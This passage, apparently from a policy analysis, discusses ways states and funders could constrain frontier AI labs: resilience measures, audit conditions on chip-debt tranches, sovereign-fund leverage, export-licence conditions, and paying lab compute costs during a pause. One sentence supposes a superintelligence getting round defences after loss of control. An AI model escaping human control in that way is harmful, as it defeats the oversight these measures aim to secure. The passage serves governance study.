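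A state could start on Rideout now by adding backup power and spare communications and by better protecting its hospitals and banks. Unlike Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, Rideout doesn't rely on threats to sabotage a rival's project. These measures would be useful even if no one ever built a superintelligence. But they would do little about loss of control inside an American lab, because a superintelligence might get round defences built against human enemies. Rideout could also make inspections harder. In the Perry World House collection, Mueller lists hiding AGI facilities among the ways to protect them, but a pause depends on everyone knowing where the data centres are. A government that wanted both Rideout and a pause would have to harden its sites without hiding them.

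### Conditions attached to the money

Funders can impose some limits without a treaty. The lenders behind Anthropic's $34.5 billion of chip debt release the money in about 16 stages of roughly $2.2 billion each. They could make each stage depend on a security audit or on letting outside evaluators into the lab. Broadcom, which guarantees most of the debt, has even more reason to ask for such conditions, because it would lose heavily if an accident led the government to shut Anthropic down.

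But lenders mainly want repayment, and a pause on sales threatens that. They may care far more about stolen weights than about a risk that would also destroy the bank. Labs can also turn to other lenders. Banks offered ByteDance more than it asked for, so a bank with awkward conditions would have lost the business. Conditions would work better if most big lenders adopted them together, or in a bust, when labs would have few other offers.

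A sovereign wealth fund with a small stake can't order a lab to stop, but before it invests, while the lab still wants its money, it can ask for conditions such as the right to see safety reports or to sell its shares back after a serious breach. Norway's fund could use its votes at Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia to press for outside audits, though it owns only a small percentage of each. The Emirates has more influence as a host, because it could require inspections at any data centre that uses its land and electricity.

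Governments can attach the strongest conditions, because they supply things that labs can't easily get elsewhere. The United States could require inspections in return for export licences, loan guarantees, federal land or priority for chips. China could do the same through its state banks and power companies. These conditions wouldn't bind a hyperscaler that used its own cash and needed no such help, so a government would need a law to cover everyone.

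A funder could also cover a lab's computing costs during a halt. Anthropic's lease payments on the chip debt would be about $8.2 billion a year, so covering them for 90 days would cost about $2 billion. Covering all its computing for that long would cost nearly $10 billion at its third-quarter 2026 rate, which is under 4% of a year's Apollo-sized spending. Paying these costs would remove one of the main reasons for a lab to keep going when its own staff wanted to stop.
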